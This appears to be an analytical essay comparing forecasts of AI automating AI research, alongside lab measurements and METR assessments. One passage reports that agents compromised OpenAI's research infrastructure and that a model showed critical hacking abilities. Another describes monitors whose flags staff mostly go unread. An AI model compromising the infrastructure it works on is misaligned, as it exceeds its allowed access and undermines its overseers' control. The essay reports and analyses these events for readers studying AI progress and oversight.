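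| Milestone | What the AI can do | Speed-up of software research | Human-only time to the next milestone | Median time with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | Everything the best coder at the company can do, much faster and in many copies | 5 | 4 years, with a 15% chance of none | 4 months |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Everything the best researcher can do, much faster and in many copies | 25 | 19 years | 4 months |
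| Superintelligent AI researcher | Exceed the best researcher by twice as much as the best exceeds the median | 250 | 95 years | 2 months |
| Artificial superintelligence | Exceed the best professionals by a similar margin at every cognitive task | 2,000 | | |

The second row shows how the method works. Nineteen years of human research would take nine months at a 25-fold speed-up and under a month at 250-fold. The speed-up rises smoothly from 25-fold to 250-fold during the step, so the step takes about four months.

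The medians for the individual steps add up to about ten months, but Kokotajlo and Lifland's median for all the steps together is about 13 months, because some steps could take far longer. Their 80% interval for superintelligence runs from June 2027 to after 2100.

**Speed-ups.** They estimated the superhuman coder's effect by multiplying guesses about the savings it would bring. Putting all the company's chips on one project at a time, most important first, might speed up research 1.5 to 3 times, and smaller experiments and less waste might each multiply that by 1.2 to 2. The product was 5.8, which they lowered to 5.

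The same method gave 417 for the superhuman researcher, which they thought was too high. They relied instead on two calculations based on surveys, which gave 26 and 24. The calculation behind the 26 has four steps:

- If everyone worked 30 times as fast with the same chips, each person would have a thirtieth of the computing per hour of thought. Extrapolating from an informal poll of six AI safety researchers, Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that this would cut their pace to 22% of what it would otherwise be, for a net speed-up of about 7.
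- Thirty times as many researchers would add a factor of 3.
- Making everyone as good as the best researcher would add a factor of 2.5. This is based on the survey of eight AI researchers mentioned earlier.
- Having so many copies of the same mind would roughly halve the total.

For the later milestones, they assumed that each step in AI ability beyond the best humans would speed up research about as much as an equal step between a median researcher and the best one.

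The 19-year estimate for human-only progress starts from two guesses. The first is that when AI matched a median researcher, the company would have done the equivalent of ten years of research at 2025 staffing. The second is that humans would need another five years to get AI to match the best researcher. Those five years would raise total effort by 50%. The next milestone is twice as far, so it takes two more 50% rises, which bring the total from 15 years to about 34, a difference of 19. If the first step took ten years instead of five, the same calculation would give 60 years.

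### Objections to the takeoff forecast

Kokotajlo and Lifland reject the argument from Amdahl's law that the slowest task limits the speed-up. They argue that if AI chose much better experiments, research could more than double in speed even if half of researchers' time still went on running experiments at the old pace, because researchers would learn more from each one. This is a good reply in principle, but it depends on how much better the choices could get. They assume that AI could eventually choose experiments at least 1,000 times better than the best people, and they have no direct measurement of that.

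Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days* illustrates what a 2,500-fold speed-up would require. Even if AI chose experiments ten times better and learned five times more from each one, avoiding bugs and other savings would have to contribute another factor of 50.

Professional forecasters at the company FutureSearch also expected slower progress. They estimated that the step from superhuman coder to superhuman researcher would take a little over six months, and the next step about a year. These estimates are still much shorter than the decades of human work that Kokotajlo and Lifland thought the two steps would take.

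The forecast also sets no limit on the speed-up, which reaches 1,000,000-fold by 2035 in the *AI 2027* scenario. Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledge that they put little effort into estimating where it would level off, and say that a plateau at 1,000-fold would not change the story much.

Some of the best-known criticism concerned a companion model that forecast when the superhuman coder would arrive. In *50* (2026), an interview on the AXRP podcast, Lifland credited Peter Johnson and a critic who writes as titotal with finding real problems in the model. He accepted some of titotal's technical points but rejected the broader argument that such forecasts have little value.

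The companion model also mistakenly treated AI that doubled the speed of research as doubling the growth rate of software indefinitely, even as ideas got harder to find. The takeoff forecast avoids this because it compares humans and AI at the same stage, when equally hard problems remain. Lifland said its weakness is that it's hard to know how to estimate the human-only years.

### The AI Futures Model and research taste

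In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced both of its *AI 2027* forecasts with the *AI Futures Model*, which covers the whole path from the present to superintelligence. Unlike the takeoff forecast, it includes growth in a company's supply of chips. In the model's three stages, AI first automates coding, then matches the best human researchers, and finally improves itself without people.

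The model separates coding from research taste, the ability to choose good experiments and learn the right things from them. Lifland told AXRP that unlimited coding labour would speed up research only perhaps 15-fold, because the company's chips would still limit its experiments. Better taste can get around that limit. An AI system with twice the taste gets twice the value from each experiment, which is as good as having twice as many chips.

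Two numbers determine whether improvements in taste alone can keep speeding up research:

- m is how many times research taste doubles when software efficiency doubles once.
- β is how many times total research effort has to double for software efficiency to double once.

Progress accelerates if m is larger than β. In the median case, m is about 0.25 and β is about 0.32, so each doubling of research speed takes about 20% longer than the last. This corresponds to an r of about 0.8 in the terms used above.

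AI Futures Project estimates β by running the model over roughly the past decade and comparing the results with what happened. For m, it combines a survey about the gap between median and top researchers with data on how fast AI has passed through the human range in other fields. Lifland said no public study had measured how research taste improves in AI, and he called this the most important parameter behind a fast explosion.

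Taste alone produces acceleration in 38% of the simulations. In 17% the acceleration is at least as strong as in the median *AI 2027* forecast, where each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. With Lifland's inputs, the model gives a 26% chance that superintelligence arrives within a year of automated coding and a 43% chance within three years. He raises these to 30% and 60%, partly because the model leaves out AI's effects on chip design, chip production and the wider economy. He told AXRP that his own median was two years, with a one-in-five chance of roughly ten years or more.

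The new model also puts the arrival of the superhuman coder later, in December 2031 with median inputs. The old model gave January 2027 or September 2028, depending on how it extrapolated AI's progress on coding tasks. AI Futures Project attributes about two years of the five-year difference to smaller effects from AI assistance before coding is fully automated, including the correction for diminishing returns. Modelling the shortage of experiment compute, expecting slower growth in chips and staff, and updating other estimates each added about a year.

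Forecasts for automated coding, an easier milestone, have since moved earlier again. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median forecast moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticises the model for depending too much on one parameter, which sets how quickly AI's progress toward longer coding tasks accelerates. Changing it can move the date of automated coding from 2028 to 2049. In mid-2026 AI Futures Project acknowledged the problem and added two other ways to estimate the date, based on how much AI speeds up programmers and on AI companies' revenue. These make that date less dependent on the parameter, but they don't settle how fast AI improves afterward, where taste matters most. Kokotajlo trusts the model less on that question than on dates.

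AI Futures Project objects that Davidson and Houlden convert every improvement into an equivalent number of extra workers, which it considers a less natural measure than better judgement, and that they adjust r by hand. Its own model does not need this conversion, but relies instead on a guess about how quickly taste improves.

### How long each round of improvement takes

Equations like those Davidson and Houlden use treat improvement as continuous, so each gain immediately helps produce the next. Toby Ord (2026) argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that this leaves out a crucial quantity, the generation time, which is the time it takes to get from an AI system to the better system it helps build. A lab might redesign the software tools around a model in seconds, but improving the first stage of training takes months, and developing a successor to today's chip-making machines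 could take decades.

In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff imagined that AI researchers were responsible for making computers faster. If the first doubling of speed took two years, the researchers would then think twice as fast and finish the second in one year, the third in six months, and so on. The doubling times add up to four years, at which point the equations give infinite speed.

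Ord proves that capability can become infinite in a finite time only if the generation times shrink fast enough to add up to a finite total. If a generation always takes at least a week, at most 52 fit into a year, and a finite gain from each can't make capability infinite. Progress can still be faster than exponential, with a growth rate that keeps rising. Ord thinks this is the more likely form of an explosion, because generation times probably can't get arbitrarily close to zero.

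In the high-r runs of Davidson and Houlden's simulation, software can improve faster than a lab could train new models. With an r of 2.4 and the other inputs at their central values, software would at one point double every five hours. A lab that needed a week to train each new model would have to double its software more than 30 times during a single training run. Their variant with retraining doesn't rule this out, because it sets no minimum length for a training run. AI Futures Project began simulating training runs in its mid-2026 update, which reduced its estimate of the chance of a very fast takeoff.

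Ord expects an explosion to go through several phases. Progress would speed up as AI shortened the loops, then continue at a steady and very fast exponential rate once the loops could get no shorter. It would level off as capability approached a ceiling, which might be well below the limits of intelligence. The ceiling could come from the type of chip, neural networks as a method, or a lack of training data in some fields.

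This argument weakens the case for a runaway explosion much more than it weakens Aschenbrenner's forecast, which doesn't depend on infinite growth. Twelve monthly generations would deliver five OOMs in a year if each were 2.6 times as efficient as the last. Ord also points out that if AI sped up research by a constant factor of ten, it would still bring a decade of progress every year.

Ord's results also limit what measurements can show. Growth rates can keep rising forever without reaching infinity, as they would if AI capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next, 30% the month after, and so on. Many economic models would treat the first few months of that pattern as the start of a runaway explosion. An r above 1 today is evidence for an explosion, but it doesn't establish that r will stay above 1.

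The choice of measure also matters. The first AI Futures Model relied on METR's time horizon, but an AI that did a narrow set of computer tasks perfectly could in theory have an infinite time horizon, even if it still couldn't learn or create as people do.

### Why the models disagree

The models differ most in r, which measures how much better AI becomes at research each time its software improves. In Davidson and Houlden's simulation, with everything else at its central value, the first year brings about 4 years of software progress if r is 0.8, 9 if it is 1.2, and 19 if it is 2. These are roughly the values of r in the AI Futures Model, Davidson and Houlden's own work, and the *AI 2027* forecast, respectively. The comparison is approximate because each group defines research ability differently, and the AI Futures Model's figure covers only research taste.

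| Model | Main assumptions | r | Speed | Where progress stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Situational Awareness | 100 million automated researchers make research ten times faster | About 2, as a lower bound | Ten years of software progress in a year or less | After at least five OOMs |
| Davidson and Houlden | Eightfold initial speed-up, fixed chips, labour can replace experiments | 1.2, falling to 0 at the limit | About a 60% chance of at least six years of software progress in one | 6 to 16 years of overall progress |
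| Kokotajlo and Lifland | Fivefold speed-up from a superhuman coder, rising to 2,000-fold, fixed chips | 1.6 to 2.8 | Superintelligence about a year after the superhuman coder | No limit in the model |
| AI Futures Project | Chips keep growing, and research taste matters most after coding is automated | About 0.8 from taste alone | 26% chance of superintelligence within a year of automated coding, 43% within three | The limits of intelligence, though some runs stall until the company gets more chips |
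| Ord | Each round of improvement takes time | No estimate | Depends on how short the rounds can get | A ceiling on capability, after a period of steady fast growth |

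## Labs' targets for automated researchers and the 2027 forecasts

Most of the models in the previous section start on the day a company has an automated AI researcher. OpenAI has set March 2028 as its target for building one, and both OpenAI and Anthropic now publish figures on how much of their research is already done by AI. With these figures we can begin to check what Aschenbrenner and the *AI 2027* team forecast for 2026 and 2027.

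### Targets and definitions

OpenAI announced two goals in an October 2025 livestream. Chief executive Sam Altman called it "plausible" that the company would have "an intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full-scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028* reported that chief scientist Jakub Pachocki presented the 2028 system as a fully autonomous researcher that could run its own projects.

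OpenAI says it reached the intern goal on schedule. Its *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, defines an intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI based the claim on its own measurements and gave no pass mark, such as a required success rate, so outsiders can't check the claim against a fixed standard.

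The description of the 2028 goal has also changed. OpenAI now says it wants an automated researcher "that can work under human supervision". That is easier to achieve than full autonomy, but people could remain the bottleneck if supervision takes much of their time. Part of the difference may come from The Decoder's paraphrase of Pachocki, though Altman's vague phrase "legitimate AI researcher" could describe either version.

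Anthropic has set no deadline for recursive self-improvement, which its *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes as an AI system fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor. The company says this is not inevitable but could come sooner than most institutions are ready for. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in 2025 that an automated AI researcher was "a few years away". Elon Musk said in March 2026 that people were "gradually getting less and less in the loop" as xAI improved its Grok models, according to ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026).

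Some companies count any use of AI to help improve models as recursive self-improvement. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that in this sense it has been going on for years, because people already use one generation of models to write code for the next.

Loose use of these terms can make the targets sound more alike than they are. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) write that the companies expect to take people completely out of AI research between 2027 and 2028. They cite OpenAI's September post and a newsletter by Jack Clark of Anthropic. But OpenAI's post promises a researcher that people supervise, so meeting its March 2028 target would still leave people involved in the research.

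| Term | What the AI does | What people still do | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated research intern (OpenAI) | Well-defined tasks, some of which take a skilled person days | Choose and direct the tasks | September 2026, which OpenAI says it met |
| Automated AI researcher (OpenAI) | Research on deep learning and alignment that leads to repeated improvements | Supervise | March 2028 |
| Recursive self-improvement (Anthropic) | Designs and develops its own successor | Nothing | None |
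| Completed handoff (Pistillo and colleagues) | All the research, the review of it and the decisions about it | Nothing | 2027 to 2028, on their reading of the companies |

Aschenbrenner's forecast requires something close to the last two rows of the table. OpenAI's 2028 target is nearer to the middle stage of his slower timetable, in which people still do part of the work.

### What OpenAI has measured

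By mid-August 2026, the typical member of OpenAI's research organisation was using more than $600 of AI output a day, valued at customer prices. One in ten was using more than $7,000. By November the heaviest users reached $23,000 a day, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026).

Until June, OpenAI's agents ran for fewer hours than its researchers worked, by the company's own count. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. Pistillo and colleagues report that the figure had risen to 5.7 by November.

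This ratio measures how long agents run, which is a poor guide to how much research they do. An agent may finish a tedious job in a tenth of the time a person would need, or spend hours on an approach that a person would have dropped immediately. The ratio is also far smaller than in the 2024 forecast, where 100 million automated researchers would join a lab with a few hundred human ones, or hundreds of thousands for each person.

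OpenAI's researchers also ran more experiments each in August than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025. The rise coincided with heavier use of agents, but OpenAI notes that its computing power grew a lot over the same period, so some of the increase would probably have happened anyway.

OpenAI sorted its agents' output using Epoch AI's list of research tasks. Every category grew between January and August. Agents wrote much more code, and people used them noticeably more for technical help and for monitoring training runs. Fewer people asked for support in one of the main internal help channels, and one team stopped holding its help sessions. High-level planning remained a tiny fraction of the agents' output. That doesn't show how much planning they did, because a decision to abandon a project takes far fewer words than the code for it. But OpenAI says that people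 still set its research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

OpenAI's most useful figures measure how often agents finish the tasks researchers give them. The company used an AI classifier to judge the outcome of real tasks and estimate how long each would have taken a person. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. The figures also exclude tasks whose outcome the classifier couldn't determine, which may include much of the open-ended work.

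A person correcting an agent must follow its work closely enough to notice mistakes. So an agent that finishes a six-hour task with two corrections saves less than six hours, and OpenAI's figures don't include how long the corrections took.

The company published a second set of figures in November. Udinmwen reports that agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs finished models. If agents fail at about half of the tasks that take a few hours, the "few days" in OpenAI's definition of an intern must refer to tasks that they can sometimes do, not tasks that a researcher can delegate without checking the results.

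OpenAI also reported delays from safety restrictions, which the models of an intelligence explosion leave out. In July it found that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It shut down the service used for training, restored it with tighter restrictions, and paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for about two weeks. On 7 August it found signs that Astra, its most advanced model, might have critical hacking abilities, and moved work on it to more secure systems. Over the following week, the chips allocated to training and experiments with Astra-class models fell by a further 59%. Researchers moved most of that computing to other models, which made up for about 85% of the decline, so the restrictions slowed research overall much less than they slowed work on Astra.

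### What Anthropic has measured

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from a few percent before the company launched its coding agent in February 2025. The share had passed 90% by November. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024.

Anthropic itself says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code regardless of quality. Even a true eightfold gain in coding would not make research eight times faster. If an engineer spent half the day writing code and only that half sped up, the whole job would go only about 1.8 times as fast. The share of code that AI writes is even less informative, since it can't rise much further even if research keeps speeding up.

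In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 of its research staff how much more they produced with its model Mythos Preview than they would without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower, and people are often bad at estimating this. Estimates also differ on how much such a gain would speed up AI progress. Anthropic has estimated that doubling overall progress would take a productivity increase about ten times larger than the one it observes, while Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that making researchers work five times as fast would be enough.

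Two of Anthropic's experiments measure research skill more directly. In one, Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. In the other, AI agents studied whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do, in 800 combined hours of work, at a cost of about $18,000. Two human researchers had closed 23% in about a week.

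These are large gains, but in both cases people chose the problem and how to score it. The agents' solution to the supervision problem also didn't transfer cleanly to models as large as the ones Anthropic sells.

Anthropic tested judgement more directly by comparing Claude's research decisions with people's. It took 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction, showed Claude the work up to that point, and asked what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, decided whether the model or the person had made the better suggestion. Mythos Preview's suggestion was judged better 64% of the time.

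Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the human had made a poor choice, so Claude was likely to beat the human more often than not. Its 64% win rate therefore doesn't show that it has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers. The rise from Opus 4.5's 51% five months earlier is better evidence that Claude's judgement is improving, since all the models were tested on the same moments, although the judge might favour suggestions that resemble its own.

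In September Anthropic published a broader measure, reporting that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Leading is level 4 on Epoch AI's scale, meaning that AI completes most of a task and people supervise. Claude at least "collaborates" on more than 90% of the work, meaning that it does large parts under close direction. Anthropic doesn't consider Claude fully autonomous in any part of the work it measured.

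The 26% comes closest to measuring what Aschenbrenner's forecast depends on, but it doesn't measure speed. Claude might lead the quarter of the work that was easiest to hand over, while the rest still limits how fast research moves. Pistillo and colleagues point to the opposite problem, that an overall share could hide a line of research in which AI already leads every task and improvements could feed back into the models without waiting for people. They suggest that companies publish the level for each kind of task and how much computing agents may use on experiments without human approval. The computing figure would be particularly useful because access to experiments is one of the main things that could hold automated researchers back.

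Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 records of agent activity a week as potentially harmful, and staff read about 50 of them. These are safety checks, so they don't measure how carefully researchers check the agents' results. But they show how a company can remove a human bottleneck before it knows whether the AI replacing it is good enough. Claude sessions at Anthropic already spend around 80% of their time waiting for a person to respond, which gives the company a strong reason to remove more human bottlenecks.

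### What outsiders have found

Outsiders seldom see the companies' internal data. *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race* (Perrigo, 2026), published in TIME, called an October 2026 report on the labs' work on self-improving AI "a rare look". METR has had the most access and has examined Anthropic's claims several times.

In May 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR agreed with the conclusion, but said it would probably have rejected it on Anthropic's evidence alone. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey that METR thought was too small, too coarse and badly framed, and had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR said that other tests had since shown the model couldn't automate research in important fields. It also criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI could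 greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

In its public report in August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, but less than twofold. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the confidential version put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

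METR's staff also spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic from the inside. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that, before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers have to take much of the conclusion on trust.

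METR's other main measure is the time horizon, the length of task (in hours of skilled human work) that a model completes half the time. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The longest horizon in March 2025 was about an hour. They estimate that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months.

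METR also tested models on tasks that depend on judgement. It asked them to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff considered none of the results useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). This fits Epoch AI's finding that agents couldn't invent a training method as good as a recent human one. Designing good tests is a routine part of a researcher's job, so a system that can't do it isn't yet an automated researcher in Aschenbrenner's sense.

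### Scoring the forecasts

The table compares Aschenbrenner's slower timetable and the *AI 2027* forecast with OpenAI's targets and what had happened by early December 2026. The *AI 2027* dates after March 2027 come from adding up the median times Kokotajlo and Lifland gave for each step.

| Period | Aschenbrenner's timetable | *AI 2027* | OpenAI's target | Events so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026–27 | Automated engineer with blind spots; work goes 1.5 to 2 times faster | Superhuman coder in March 2027; software research 5 times faster | Research intern by September 2026 | OpenAI says it met the target; METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before |
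| 2027–28 | AI does over 90% of a researcher's job; progress at least 3 times faster | Superhuman researcher in July 2027 (25 times), superintelligent researcher in November (250 times), superintelligence in January 2028 (2,000 times) | Automated researcher under human supervision by March 2028 | Claude leads 26% of Anthropic's research work |
| 2028–29 | Full automation; progress at least 10 times faster, then superintelligence | After superintelligence | None | |

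Aschenbrenner's forecast for the first stage has held up well. He expected an automated engineer that was very good at coding and weak elsewhere, which fairly describes agents that write most of Anthropic's code but can't design a useful test for METR. The speed-up is also about what he expected, although METR's estimate isn't quite the same measure as his, because it includes gains from extra computing as well as from research and covers only tasks with clear answers.

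It is too early to score the later stages, and success at the first stage is limited evidence for them. A speed-up of about two times could continue to grow, or it could level off at the two to six times that some estimates of the compute bottleneck imply.

*AI 2027* set a much faster pace, and its forecasters had become less confident in it before METR's assessment came out. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published five days after that assessment, estimates that AI is speeding up progress at Anthropic 1.7-fold and calculates that this acceleration is five months ahead of the original scenario. The forecasters all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this as the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than employ the best human team in the world without AI.

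Kokotajlo, who had the earliest forecast in the group, had given a 50% chance of reaching that point before 2029. Less than three months earlier, his version of the group's model had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November 2026 at under 4%. Others were surprised too. Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz himself was not surprised.

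Lifland and colleagues made the new forecast in several ways.

| Method | When a superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Keep only the runs of their model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Extend the recent improvement in research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in AI's contribution as models score higher on benchmarks | July or December 2027 |
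| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much work Claude leads | Late 2027 |
| Extend employees' estimates of their own productivity | Mid-2028 |

The dates agree fairly well, but the methods behind them aren't independent. Most rely on figures from Anthropic, and METR's assessment had the largest influence on the forecast. METR would not have been surprised by a speed-up of only 1.3x. A speed-up that small would remove much of the reason for changing the forecast.

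The February 2027 date is the most fragile. Very few runs of the model reach a 1.7-fold speed-up by November 2026, and those that do use unusually fast settings throughout. If the true speed-up is smaller, the method selects the wrong runs. When Lifland and colleagues also required the runs to match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, the predicted dates moved later. They call their search for the model's flaws highly preliminary.

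Technology writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that the companies' own data contradict these forecasts. OpenAI and Google have published figures on the length of tasks their agents can do inside the company with 80% success. Naam calculates that the task lengths in the original *AI 2027* scenario are more than 110 times as long as those the companies observe. An extrapolation of METR's benchmark gives 26.7 hours for the best model in September, while the companies' figures work out to about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than either forecast predicts.

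Naam is right that benchmark scores are a poor guide to how reliably agents do everyday research, but the gap is partly a result of how Naam measures it. A standard of 80% success is very sensitive to tasks that fail for reasons other than length. If more than a fifth of researchers' requests are impossible or too vague, no model can reach 80% at any length. The extrapolation was probably too high as well, since METR's tests found a 27-hour horizon at the much easier standard of 50%. The gap is smaller at 50%. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two- to four-hour tasks without help, which suggests a horizon of two or three hours, about a tenth of METR's figure. Anthropic hasn't published comparable data, so its agents might be ahead of OpenAI's.

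METR's trend would have to speed up considerably to match the *AI 2027* scenario, as Kokotajlo and Lifland expect it to once AI does more of the research. If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months from 27 hours, it will reach a month of human work in about September 2027 and a year of work in the autumn of 2028. By then the *AI 2027* scenario has had superintelligence for most of a year. Year-long tasks would come within reach in the last stage of Aschenbrenner's slower timetable, though AI would still fail at half of them.

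## How strong the feedback from AI to AI research is now

METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, but this doesn't show whether the speed-up can sustain itself. In September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues proposed a test of whether AI progress shows self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that AI systems alone would make progress speed up, with no growth in researchers, chips or other outside inputs. They prefer this term to "recursive self-improvement", which is used loosely.

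### The condition

Better algorithms affect later discoveries directly, because what researchers already know makes the next improvement easier or harder to find. They also affect them through the models. Better algorithms produce a more capable model, and a more capable model does more research. Acceleration sustains itself if:

direct effect + (effect of algorithms on capability × effect of capability on discovery) > 1

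Each effect is an elasticity. The threshold is 1 because growth is measured as a percentage. When software is 1% more efficient, a lab's monthly improvement has to be 1% larger in absolute terms to keep the same growth rate.

Suppose a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency directly raises the amount of new improvement by 0.6%. It also raises model capability by 0.5%, and each 1% of capability raises new improvement by 0.6%, which adds another 0.3%. The total is 0.9%, less than the original 1%, so growth slows. If models were twice as useful in research, the total would be 1.2%, and growth would speed up.

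In the idea production function, the direct effect is 1 − β. If better software simply let a lab run proportionally more copies of its models, the effect through the models would be λ, and the condition would reduce to r > 1. Cunningham and colleagues replace the assumption about copies with how much more research gets done when a lab's models improve, which the lab could measure.

### Where the 15% and the 9% come from

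To apply the test, they rearrange it into three factors:

r × (research effort gained per unit of capability) × (capability gained from better algorithms) > 1

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Among past models, the score rises about 4.5 points each time training compute doubles. They assume that doubling software efficiency has the same effect, since either one doubles effective compute. If r is 1, as they estimate, the loop sustains itself only if a 4.5-point gain doubles research effort, which means each point must raise research effort by roughly 15%.

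Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7. By this test, Anthropic would have reached self-sustaining acceleration if switching to the newer model had made its research 15% more productive.

The 9% comes from comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, alongside Anthropic's coding agent, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. Anthropic's staff have since estimated that AI makes them about four times as productive, and a fourfold gain over 16 points compounds to 9% a point. The threshold, compounded in the same way, is nearer 17%, so the feedback loop is a little over half as strong as it would have to be.

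### How much the two numbers could move

In their research note for METR, Cunningham and Whitfill call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. The threshold depends on three uncertain inputs: how fast software improves, how fast research effort grows, and how much of the software progress turns into capability.

| Assumption | Gain needed per ECI point |
|---|---|
| Published calibration | 15% |
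| Software improves tenfold a year instead of threefold | 7% |
| Research effort grows fivefold a year instead of threefold | 23% |
| Better algorithms raise capability half as much when compute stays fixed | 31% |

A return of 9% would be enough under Epoch AI's newer best guess of tenfold software progress. The other two changes are about as plausible. Research effort may be growing faster now that labs give more of their computing to coding agents, and many past algorithms worked best in larger training runs.

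The 9% is probably too high as an average. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is very likely an overestimate, and it describes the productivity of people, who supply only part of research effort. If labour has a weight of a third, as in Ho and Whitfill, a fourfold gain in labour multiplies total research effort by only 1.6, or about 3% a point. The calculation also combines a productivity gain from a survey about Mythos Preview with a score from Opus 4.8. If Mythos Preview has the higher score, the return per point is lower still.

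But an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise. If the first eight points made staff only 1.2 times as productive, the other eight would account for a 3.3-fold gain, or about 16% a point. Cunningham and colleagues expect the return to be rising, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. The share of OpenAI's research compute that goes to coding agents has also grown 100-fold, which suggests that the company finds them much more valuable than it did.

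### Naam's case that the loop is far too weak

Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimated that the feedback loop from AI to AI research would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. Naam expects very rapid AI progress by the standards of other technologies, but no sudden jump to superintelligence soon.

Naam's chart of the loop's strength isn't an independent measurement, because it uses Cunningham and colleagues' model. Their own calibration implies a shortfall of less than twofold, but a second method in their paper for estimating the return gives a much weaker loop.

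The second method multiplies the value of a one-point rise in a model's score, measured in extra copies of the model, by the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues derive from 2023 work by Villalobos and Atkinson that one point is worth 15% to 30% more copies. If a lab spends 10% of its research budget on running AI researchers, one more point raises research effort by 1.5% to 3%. That is 5 to 10 times below the threshold, the same range as Naam's estimate.

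No lab has published that share, so the 10% is only an illustration. The loop gets stronger as the share rises, and would reach the threshold at half the budget with the more favourable value for a point. The value of a point is also out of date, because it combines two studies that used different tasks and generations of models. It could be much higher if a smarter model can do research that no number of copies of a weaker model could.

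Naam's conclusion therefore depends on AI researchers still having a small share of the budget. That assumption was reasonable for the years used in the calibration but may already be wrong at the leading labs. Naam concedes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that better data could change the conclusion.

### What a doubled pace at Anthropic implies

METR's assessment of Anthropic came out in November, after both of these estimates. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment, thinks it implies a much larger boost to researchers than the headline figure suggests. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backward from a doubling of overall progress:

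- Capability depends on training compute as well as algorithms. If only algorithms sped up, they must be improving two to three times as fast as before.
- Finding algorithms takes experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally, labour must have risen by the square of that, or four to nine times.
- Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so labour has to keep rising just to hold the new pace. Cotra's rough guess for the present is about ten times.

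Anthropic staff informally report a roughly twelvefold gain. In its filing to go public, the company said it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, defined as progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much. Cotra interprets METR's findings as showing that Anthropic has already crossed that threshold.

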